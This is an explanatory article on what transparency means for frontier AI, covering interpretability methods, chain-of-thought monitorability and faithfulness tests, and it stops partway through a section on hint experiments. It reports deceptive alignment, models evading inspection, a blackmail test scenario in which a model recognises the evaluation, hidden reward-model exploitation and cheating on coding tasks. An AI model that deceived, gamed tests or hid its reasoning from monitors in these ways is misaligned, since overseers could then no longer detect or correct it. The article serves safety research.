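# Transparency in AI safety: what the term means for frontier systems

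## What is being made visible, to whom, and for what purpose

In AI safety, a system is transparent to a party when that party can obtain and understand specified information about the system, or about the company that built it, for some purpose. Researchers, companies and legislators apply the word "transparency" to several things, including research into a model's internal computation, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, the reports companies publish about their models, and the release of a model for anyone to download. A system can be transparent in one of these ways and opaque in the others, so a reader learns very little from being told only that a model is "transparent".

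### The basic vocabulary

Most of the argument concerns large language models. These models take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute how probable each possible next token is. To train a model, its developer (a company or laboratory) uses software that adjusts a huge set of numbers, the weights, until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text, the training data. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) reported that models of its time had hundreds of billions of weights, or even more than a trillion, and were trained on about as many tokens.

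The developer then usually trains the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Another company may adapt the resulting model to its own business, or put it inside a search engine along with filters and other software. Liao and Wortman Vaughan rightly want people to keep these stages apart when they discuss transparency, because a fact about the original model may not hold for a product built on it.

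A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Many models write intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's testing, risks and safeguards, usually released with the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only over the internet.

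### A word without an agreed definition

Liao and Wortman Vaughan state that there is no agreed definition of transparency. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, reviewed the literature and listed seven definitions, each from a different line of work. In research on reproducibility, transparency means that a developer has published enough for someone else to reproduce a system's performance. In research on data collection, it means that a company explains its data gathering and privacy policy in terms consumers can understand. In interpretability research, it means an explanation that helps someone understand how the system functions. A company could meet the data collection definition with one well-written web page without publishing nearly enough for anyone to reproduce its system's performance. Mei and colleagues complain that people talk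 past each other as a result, with policymakers making vague demands and engineers building things that may not address the concerns behind them.

Some of the disagreement is about what the word means. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy et al., 2021) contrasts three uses. Transparency as explainability means that someone can account for what the system did, such as why it turned down a loan application. Transparency as disclosure means that a system's makers give detailed information about it to buyers, users or the public. Transparency as invisibility comes from older computing usage and means nearly the reverse. Engineers call a process transparent when the user never notices it, as when a program fetches a file from a remote machine and the file appears to be on the user's own disk.

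Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, called the disclosure sense and the invisibility sense irreconcilable. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, distinguish seeing into a system from seeing through it, as a practised user does when attending to the task and forgetting the tool. They want designers to care about both, but accept that one can exist without the other. Experts may perfectly understand a broken device that gets in its users' way, and a device that works smoothly may be impenetrable inside. A chatbot with a clean interface and fluent answers is very transparent in the old computing sense, but this does little for safety and may even do harm if it makes the user less careful.

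A company can also disclose a great deal without explaining anything. In assessing disclosure, Saxon and colleagues distinguish whether a description contains enough to rebuild the system from whether a layperson could read it. They used software to score both in a pilot study of 55 abstracts describing language-technology systems meant for ordinary users. More complete abstracts tended to be written in a less accessible style on one measure of completeness (a correlation of −0.33), but there was no significant relation on the other. This small study of academic abstracts is at most a hint about what happens when companies write at length about frontier models.

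### Four questions

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency as always being of some object X, for some audience A, and for some purpose P. Under this definition, X is transparent when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to A, and is enough for A to achieve P.

Each of those conditions can fail while the others hold. If a developer never recorded where its training data came from, that information is not available to anybody. Information can also exist but be inaccessible. Hayes and colleagues imagine a civil-society group that wants to judge whether a tool for predicting reoffending is fair, but the tool's owner refuses to let the group examine it. A crucial fact in a footnote that no search turns up is hardly accessible either. A group that does get the information may be unable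 to understand it, or may find that it is not relevant to its question.

Hayes and colleagues also separate transparency from openness. Openness is the attitude of an organisation that chooses to be forthcoming, whereas transparency is a state of affairs that can come about against the organisation's will. Edward Snowden's leaks gave the public some transparency about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, although the agency had not been open at all.

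Their formula leaves out the means by which information becomes visible, and for AI it needs to include them. An outsider might learn the same fact about a model from the developer's own report, a legal filing, a leak, a downloadable file or an inspector's visit, and the chances of being able to check it vary enormously with the source. Adding the means gives four questions that define any claim about transparency: transparency of what, to whom, by what means, and for what purpose?

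Someone might want to see the weights, the training data, the results of safety tests or the decisions of the company's management. Andrada and colleagues would add the energy a system consumes and the labour behind its hardware, which people tend to forget because software seems to have no physical existence.

Different audiences need to know different things. Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe the main cases: a developer's engineers have to debug the model, a firm that builds on it has to judge whether it suits the job, a user has to decide how far to rely on an answer, and a person affected by the system may want to know what recourse they have. Regulators and auditors want to know about the development process itself.

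Liao and Wortman Vaughan describe four means of transparency that researchers commonly use: reports on a model, published evaluation results, explanations of the model's outputs, and statements of how uncertain those outputs are. Turilli and Floridi add a condition that applies to all four, which is that an organisation should disclose how it produced its information along with the information itself. A financial statement is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the accountants collected and interpreted the figures, and a safety score is of little use without a description of the test.

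Asking what transparency is for keeps it from becoming an end in itself. Turilli and Floridi argue that transparency is a condition that can help or hinder ethical principles, such as accountability and safety, rather than an ethical principle itself. Information helps when it is true and sufficient, and hinders when it is false, partial or excessive.

### Three sources of opacity

It also matters why someone lacks the information. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity, and Hayes and colleagues use the same division.

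One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. An owner may withhold information to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming the system, sometimes so completely that people do not know an algorithm has made a decision about them. The remedy is disclosure, either voluntary or required by law. Where the owner has a good reason not to publish, giving an auditor confidential access may be enough.

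A system can also be opaque because the observer lacks the skill to understand it. Most people cannot read code or judge a statistical evaluation, so publishing more of either does not help them. They need plain-language explanations, education, or experts they have reason to trust who can read the material for them.

The last source is the scale and complexity of machine learning. Even an expert with complete access cannot follow the system's computation, because it involves vast numbers of interdependent values that do not correspond to steps of human reasoning. Only research can help, unless the developer is willing to use a simpler kind of model. Mei and colleagues point out that some simple models, such as decision trees, are explainable by construction but lack the flexibility of neural networks, which include large language models.

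A remedy for one source of opacity mostly doesn't work on the others, though people who propose one often seem to expect it to. Suppose a law forced a developer to publish its model's weights. The weights would no longer be secret, but a layperson would gain nothing directly, and an expert would have up to a trillion numbers to interpret. This is roughly the gap between seeing and understanding that is central to Ananny and Crawford's critique of transparency. Similarly, if researchers learned to explain any model from its weights, outsiders would be no better off if the developer kept those weights private.

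How serious the last kind of opacity is depends partly on how opacity is defined. In a definition that Hayes and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. By this definition, large machine-learning systems are almost inescapably opaque to humans. Hayes and colleagues lean towards Claus Beisbart's account, in which opacity depends on how difficult something is to come to know and understand, and the aims of the inquiry determine what is relevant. This standard seems more useful for safety work because it allows that someone can understand why a model refused a particular request without understanding the whole model.

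### What a model can do and how it works

Liao and Wortman Vaughan define transparency as "enabling relevant stakeholders to form an appropriate understanding" of a model or system's capabilities and limitations, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. An "appropriate" understanding need not be complete or the same for everyone, but even a long, candid document would fail their test if it left readers with a wrong idea of the model.

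Within this they distinguish functional from mechanistic understanding. Functional understanding is knowledge of what a model can do. Testers who send a model a thousand requests for help with malicious software, and count the refusals, gain functional understanding. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of how the model works, in terms of its parts and processes. It would take an account of the internal computation that leads to a refusal to supply that. (Kathleen Creel and Zachary Lipton have each drawn finer distinctions about what it is to understand a system's workings.)

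Functional evidence is far easier to get, and for many purposes it is enough. Someone who wants a chatbot to summarise contracts can try it on contracts. But functional evidence covers only the cases people have tried. Liao and Wortman Vaughan stress that not even a model's creators can fully anticipate its capabilities before seeing how it handles a given input, that the same prompt can produce different answers, and that providers change their models without giving details. A mechanistic account might support predictions about untried cases, including the worrying case of a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. But Liao and Wortman Vaughan also wrote in 2023 that no existing technique gave a complete picture of a large model's knowledge or the reasoning behind its output.

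### Whom current practice serves

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to find out how well current transparency practices serve different audiences. The respondents were 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The builders include staff who put AI models into products, so the group is much broader than the developers of frontier models. Among end-users, 28% said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

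The groups wanted much the same things. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, confidence indicators, privacy information and independent audits, and every group's average was between 82 and 84 on a 100-point scale. But the groups differed in whether they thought their tools provided these features. Averaged over the features, 47% of end-users who gave a definite answer said their tool provided the feature, compared with 65% of builders and 60% of policymakers. For example, although system cards are public, only 29% of end-users had heard of them or used them, compared with 73% of builders.

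Smith and colleagues also have some of the best evidence that purpose matters. They showed end-users a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic North Pole and asked which kinds of further information would be most useful. Only 12% put a statement of the system's limits among their top three, compared with 44% of the same people when the answer was about the causes of a long headache.

None of the three groups is a random sample. Of the 400 respondents, 290 came through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through the team's professional networks. According to the main text, the builders came mostly from Prolific, but according to an appendix, they came mostly from the networks. This discrepancy matters because acquaintances of transparency researchers may know an unusual amount about system cards. About two thirds of the respondents came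 from the United States and South Africa.

The survey also included only 56 policymakers. Even with random sampling, a percentage based on 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the difference between 53% and 49% is too small to interpret. The gap between either figure and 28% is less likely to be due to chance. The figures also record perceptions, and as many as 121 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available. Seven of the 13 features concern governance, including audits and information about training data, but the survey asked only whether respondents believed that a tool they used regularly or had used recently provided them. The answers therefore reveal little about whether safety researchers or regulators get what they need from a frontier developer.

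### One comparison, worked through

One developer might release a model with open weights and say nothing about its training data, while another might keep its model closed and publish a 200-page system card.

| | Open weights, undisclosed training data | Closed model, long system card |
|---|---|---|
| Of what? | The weights, and whatever an investigator can work out from them | The developer's tests, the risks it reports and the safeguards it describes |
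| To whom? | Formally anyone; in practice, people with the hardware and the expertise | Formally anyone; in practice, people who know that system cards exist and can follow one |
| By what means? | Direct inspection and experiment | The developer's own account |
| For what purpose? | Research on internal computation; independent tests | Judging whether the model suits a use; learning what the developer says it tested |

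Whether the open-weight model or the closed one serves an outsider better depends on what the outsider wants to know. A researcher who wants to trace the computation behind a refusal needs the open-weight model, though it may still be too complex for her to succeed. A hospital that wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice might find an answer in the closed model's system card within an afternoon, but it would have to trust the developer's results. With the open-weight model, it would have to design and run the tests itself, which takes far more work but produces results it can vouch for.

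If one developer releases its model's weights and another publishes a system card, each could call its model transparent with some justification. But a novelist who wants to know whether either company trained on her books might still not find out. The weights contain no list of sources, so downloading them will not settle the question, and the system card will help only if its developer chose to describe the training data in that much detail.

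## Understanding how a model works inside

Transparency can also mean understanding the computation inside a model. This mostly concerns researchers with access to the weights, and their main obstacle is the opacity that Burrell attributed to the scale and complexity of machine learning.

### Lipton's levels, and explanations after the fact

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides ways of interpreting a model into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives other information about the model or its outputs. Lipton considers the transparency of the whole model, its components and its training algorithm.

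He calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. A short decision tree is simulatable. A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a simple formula for house prices, for example, one parameter might be the price of an extra square metre. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training algorithm.

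Large language models are far from simulatable. If a model has 100 billion weights and uses each one once per token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,200 years to compute a single token. Such a model isn't decomposable either, because nobody can say what any one of its weights means. Its algorithmic transparency is mixed, because engineers know the training procedure but have few guarantees about what it will produce.

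The meanings of these terms have changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton on small models, limiting the depth of standard decision trees so that a person can simulate them. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. An open-weight language model arguably meets that definition, even if its developer never explained the training process.

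Post-hoc methods avoid the problem of scale by not describing the mechanism. Some use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that these methods show which parts of an input influenced a prediction without requiring any understanding of the model's internal structure. The philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses another method, LIME, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019). LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs for inputs close to the one in question. If a diagnostic system outputs "flu", LIME can give the doctor a rationale, although the system weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never contained that rationale in readable form. The doctor may find the rationale useful, but it describes the system's behaviour near one case and could be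 quite wrong about a patient with unusual symptoms.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computational system that a skilled person with full access might still lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

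Her examples come from science. Climate modellers join many smaller models together and patch the code until the combined model runs. The patches have no theoretical motivation, yet they may change the algorithm, so a model can be functionally opaque even though people wrote every line of it. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and discovered coding errors. The field had not noticed these errors, which is a failure of structural transparency. When cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer, studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal the fault, so someone has to examine that particular run on that machine.

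Creel claims that each of these forms can exist without the others. She argues mainly against Paul Humphreys, who held that a model becomes transparent once people can break its process into acceptable steps. Creel replies that anyone can trace any program step by step, at least in principle, without learning how the steps combine to produce the result. She makes a related objection to Lipton's simulatability, that a person might follow one path through a program, such as the path that leads straight to an error message, and understand nothing about the rest.

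Creel's case against Humphreys seems right, and neural networks illustrate it most clearly. But the forms of transparency are related in practice. Creel accepts that work on one sometimes improves another, and most research on the insides of language models uses records of individual runs to work out the algorithm.

### The three forms in a large transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a result from the vector there, and sometimes from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds that result to the vector. After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and uses the scores to choose the next token.

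Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The developer's engineers know the training algorithm because they wrote or chose it. At each step, the software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error in the model's predictions, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Functional transparency is close to complete for the training algorithm.

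When a model adds two numbers or refuses a request, it uses a procedure it learned in training. Nobody wrote that procedure, and the developer has no description of it. Reading the code doesn't help much, because the program that runs a transformer consists largely of instructions to multiply matrices and is the same before training, when the output is gibberish, as it is afterwards. Training changes only the weights. A map of the components would not provide the missing description either, because, as Creel notes of neural networks, the units are tiny, simple and extremely numerous.

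Run transparency is the easiest of the three to get. An engineer can save the prompt, the weights, the software settings and every activation (the numbers the model computes along the way). This record might show that a faulty chip or an unexpected instruction in the prompt caused a strange answer. But if a model has 100 layers and its vectors have 10,000 numbers each, saving just one vector per layer for each token of a 1,000-token prompt produces a billion numbers. Even with a complete record, the engineer would still lack an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

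An investigator with access to every weight can run the model on any input, record the run in full, and change the model to see what happens. But this access doesn't show her what algorithm the model has learned, or what it will do with an input nobody has tried.

Someone who knows how a model's parts interact might still not know what they represent. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, draws on Florian Boge's distinction between having no insight into how a model operates and having no insight into what it represents. An analyst checking a loan model for discrimination might establish exactly how one group of activations affects a decision, but would still need to know whether they represent the applicant's income or her neighbourhood.

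### How much of the model researchers would need to understand

Researchers have to reconstruct the algorithm a model has learned, and how much of it they need to reconstruct depends on what they want to rule out. Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) lists goals for this research, roughly in order of difficulty.

Hubinger separates inspecting a finished model from understanding the training process that produced it. Inspection might show that a model contains a certain mechanism, while a study of training might show when the mechanism appeared and what in the data caused it. His best example of studying training is Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they make the model more likely to predict "B". Olsson and colleagues found that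 induction heads develop during an abrupt phase in the training of essentially all transformer language models.

He also distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. With best-case transparency, researchers can pick a piece of the model and work out what it does. Worst-case transparency is the ability to answer questions about the entire model, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere. A researcher who finds a component that detects cats has best-case transparency. To show that a model contains no cat detector, she would have to account for every component and for what the components do in combination.

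Safety mostly requires understanding the worst case, because showing that one part of a model is harmless doesn't show that no part is dangerous. Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training. Such a model might misbehave only in circumstances that testers can hardly simulate, so good behaviour in tests can't rule out deception. It might also use simple strategies to evade inspection, such as not thinking about deception very often. Hubinger therefore distinguishes methods that work on non-deceptive models from those that work even when a model is trying to evade them. Methods of the first kind are safe to rely on only if there is some other reason to believe that the model isn't deceptive.

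An inspection method can also become less reliable when developers use it in training. Suppose a method indicates that a model has a goal involving gold coins, and the developer trains the model until the indication disappears. Training may have removed the goal, or it may have changed the model so that the method no longer detects it. Hubinger wants methods that remain reliable when used this way. In 2022 he judged that there had been essentially no progress on them, even for best-case properties.

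### How researchers find features and trace circuits

Most current methods look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The concepts' directions overlap, but this doesn't cause too much confusion because only a few concepts are active at once.

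*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares the main ways of finding and connecting features. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen concept from the model's activations. Probes take little compute to train, but they may recover information that the model contains and never uses. Sparse dictionary learning doesn't require researchers to choose concepts in advance. Software breaks activations down into a large set of directions, few of which are active at a time, and researchers interpret each direction by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, and the labels depend on the researchers' interpretation.

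To trace a circuit, researchers estimate how strongly each feature influences the others as the model processes one prompt. They record this in an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to a particular output. The graph applies only to that prompt, and the same model may use a different circuit for another.

These diagrams prove little until researchers test them by changing the model's internal activity. If researchers believe that a feature represents Texas and that the model is using it to name a state capital, they can replace it with the feature for another state and see whether the answer changes to that state's capital. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of test throughout their paper, which the developer Anthropic published in July 2026.

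### A lens for words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a vector in the middle of the model and estimates how a small change to it would affect the words the model writes, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they compute a matrix:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

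Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same or a later position. The fraction is the rate at which h_final,t′ changes with h_ℓ,t, and E is an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by the averaged matrix and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of tokens. Averaging removes effects specific to any one text and leaves a general disposition to say a word.

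One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then measured how much of each activation lay along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts at every token position, and changed nothing else. The model's top answer changed to "6".

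The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 each gave the answer that matched the alternative in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would simply insert the new answer. To test this, the team compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, at the median, as it should if the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. In Creel's terms, this is functional transparency for one step of the learned algorithm. It doesn't explain how the model gets from webs to spiders.

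The team uses the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few lens directions. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In another experiment with 90 prompts, the researchers found the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. When they swapped the outside part while holding the relevant J-space values fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%.

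For safety, the computations that bypass the J-space are at least as important. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model had the information that the text was Spanish in some other form, and its routine text prediction did not depend on the part that the lens could read.

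Removing the strongest J-space directions had similarly uneven effects. Accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but hardly fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. In its plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic wrote that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This is too strong, because Sonnet 4.5 was seriously impaired but did not lose these functions entirely. On several tasks, including translation and summarisation, it performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

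### Using the lens to audit a model

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a well-known test in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The team then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to testing and fiction. After that, the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

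This is probably the paper's best argument for looking inside models. A developer that relied on the behavioural test would have recorded a perfect score that depended partly on the model recognising the test. Deleting 28 directions may disturb the model in other ways, so the 7% does not estimate what it would do in a real company. The model still declined in the great majority of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

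Another experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in a reward model (software that scores answers during training) and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even on unrelated prompts. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and an older method called the logit lens found neither word in the model that had the aim. However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who did not know the secret would have to notice those two words in a list made up mostly of ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

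The team also compared successive versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, a modest example of Hubinger's transparency about training. After the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, but before any reinforcement learning (training by reward), words such as "fake" and "secretly" already appeared at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests. Later safety training reduced the signal but did not eliminate it.

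Anthropic built the method and tested it on its own closed models, so outside checks are especially valuable. It invited comments from several experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the work an important step for interpretability. Their reservations are mostly about the paper's comparison with conscious access in the human brain. For example, they question whether concepts enter the J-space in the same all-or-nothing way. The lens's value for auditing doesn't depend on that comparison,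 and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### How reliable interpretability can become

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal a wide range of problems before a model's release, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He presented this as a race because models might become extremely powerful before anyone understood them.

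Around the same time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for dictionary learning. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and found that simple linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on the autoencoders' features, particularly on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against using them for one practical task, but it isn't evidence that models are impossible to understand, and linear probes also use the model's internals.

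Nanda makes a broader argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He doubts that interpretability will provide high confidence that a model is safe, because the methods are imperfect and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He has the same doubt about behavioural testing. He still considers interpretability worth having as one layer of defence among several. This view is consistent with his later replication of the J-space findings.

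Anthropic's researchers are likewise cautious. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan would have to show up there. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a plan built around a concept with no short name might not appear clearly. The researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists it produces. The lens also represents a model's thoughts as separate words, so an auditor who saw "user", "deceive" and "refuse" together could not tell from them whether the model intends to deceive the user or refuses to.

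Whether the lens would detect dangerous behaviour depends largely on the kind of computation that produces it. A model that had to invent a way around unfamiliar safeguards would presumably need flexible reasoning, and the experiments suggest that much flexible reasoning passes through the J-space. That is a reason for optimism. But misbehaviour that training had rewarded thousands of times might become as automatic as writing grammatical Spanish, and the lens could then miss it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

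Developers could also make the lens less useful by training on its output. If a company penalised a model whenever "fake" or "secretly" appeared there, it would face Hubinger's gold coin problem, and a reading without such words would be much less informative than before.

The optimists' case is stronger when a method finds something. In the blackmail test, the words "leverage" and "fictional" gave researchers a specific hypothesis, which they could then test by intervening. Finding nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that a method detects such aims 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing would then reduce the chance to about 2%. That would be useful to know, but people would want much more confidence before giving such a model control of anything important. The 80%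 would also have to hold for models that are trying to evade the method, and tests on models with deliberately planted aims may not reliably show whether it does.

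## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text, and what it writes may not match the computation that produced the answer. Still, a chain of thought seems to offer an easier kind of transparency than methods that read the model's internal computation, because it is usually ordinary prose that a person can follow without the weights or any training in interpretability.

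Researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning doesn't show how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that almost a quarter of the past year's papers using chains of thought (244 of 1,000) also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42).

### Four meanings of "visible reasoning"

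Someone who calls a model's reasoning visible may mean that a particular party can read it. The developer might see the whole text while customers see a summary. They may also mean that the text is legible, so that a reader can follow it, or that it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text states what actually caused the answer. Or they may mean that the text makes the model monitorable. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can use the text to detect a specified behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task.

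A model can have any of these properties without the next. If a developer published a full chain of thought that had drifted into a private shorthand, readers would have access to it but couldn't follow it. A legible chain of thought is unfaithful if the model chose option B because a note in the prompt gave B as the answer, then wrote an argument from chemistry that never mentions the note. A trading agent might accurately write that it is buying shares because Dana recommended them, but a monitor looking for insider trading will miss the violation if it doesn't know that Dana sits on the company's board.

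Monitorability doesn't require public access, because a developer can monitor reasoning that it shows to nobody else. It can also draw on evidence beyond the chain of thought. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into text

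*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for using written reasoning as a safety tool. Its roughly forty authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. They want developers to run automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

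Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and sideways to later positions in the text, but never back down. A result that first appears in layer 90 of a 100-layer model can reach layer 10 at the next position only if the model writes it out as a token, which enters at the bottom layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence without writing anything. For a longer series of dependent steps, it has to use the text as working memory, as a person doing long multiplication writes down the intermediate figures.

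This shows only that the text must carry some of the information. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand it, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as humans do. The researchers also expect many of the worst things a model could do, such as copying its weights out of the company or sabotaging research undetected, to require long planning. If so, the planning should appear in the text.

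Current training methods also help keep written reasoning informative. Developers who train reasoning models with reinforcement learning typically reward the final answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look harmless. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought, and one that was deceived by a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to.

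Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to reason in text and its propensity to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even when they could complete the task without doing so. A monitor can use this text, but the propensity is fragile because a model could lose it without becoming less capable.

Even on hard tasks the argument has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. A model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a database with one command, may need hardly any reasoning, especially once companies give agents broad access to important systems. And a task counts as hard only if the given model can't do it without writing out its reasoning, so the argument covers fewer tasks as models improve.

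### How developers could lose the opportunity

The most obvious way to lose monitorability is to train on the reasoning directly. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Hubinger describes a similar problem with training a model until an inspection method stops detecting a goal.

Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that please people may also change how it reasons. A developer that uses a monitor only to find and fix flawed training tasks may still end up, over many training runs, favouring models whose cheating the monitor doesn't catch.

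Korbak and colleagues also worry that scaling up reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes will weaken the pressure on a model to reason in legible English. New architectures could remove the written reasoning altogether by letting a model pass vectors instead of words back to its earlier layers.

The paper asks developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when training and releasing models. For example, a developer whose model became less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier version. But the paper accepts that a small loss of monitorability might be justified if training directly on the reasoning made a model much better aligned. This seems reasonable, although it leaves a developer under commercial pressure plenty of room to decide that a loss was justified.

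### Planting hints in test questions

The best-known evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the researchers gave two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A.

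A later replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, lists the six kinds of hint. In one, the user suggests an answer. In another, ten worked examples each have a black square beside the chosen option, and the real question has a square too. Others put an answer in the question's metadata or in what looks like leaked grading code.

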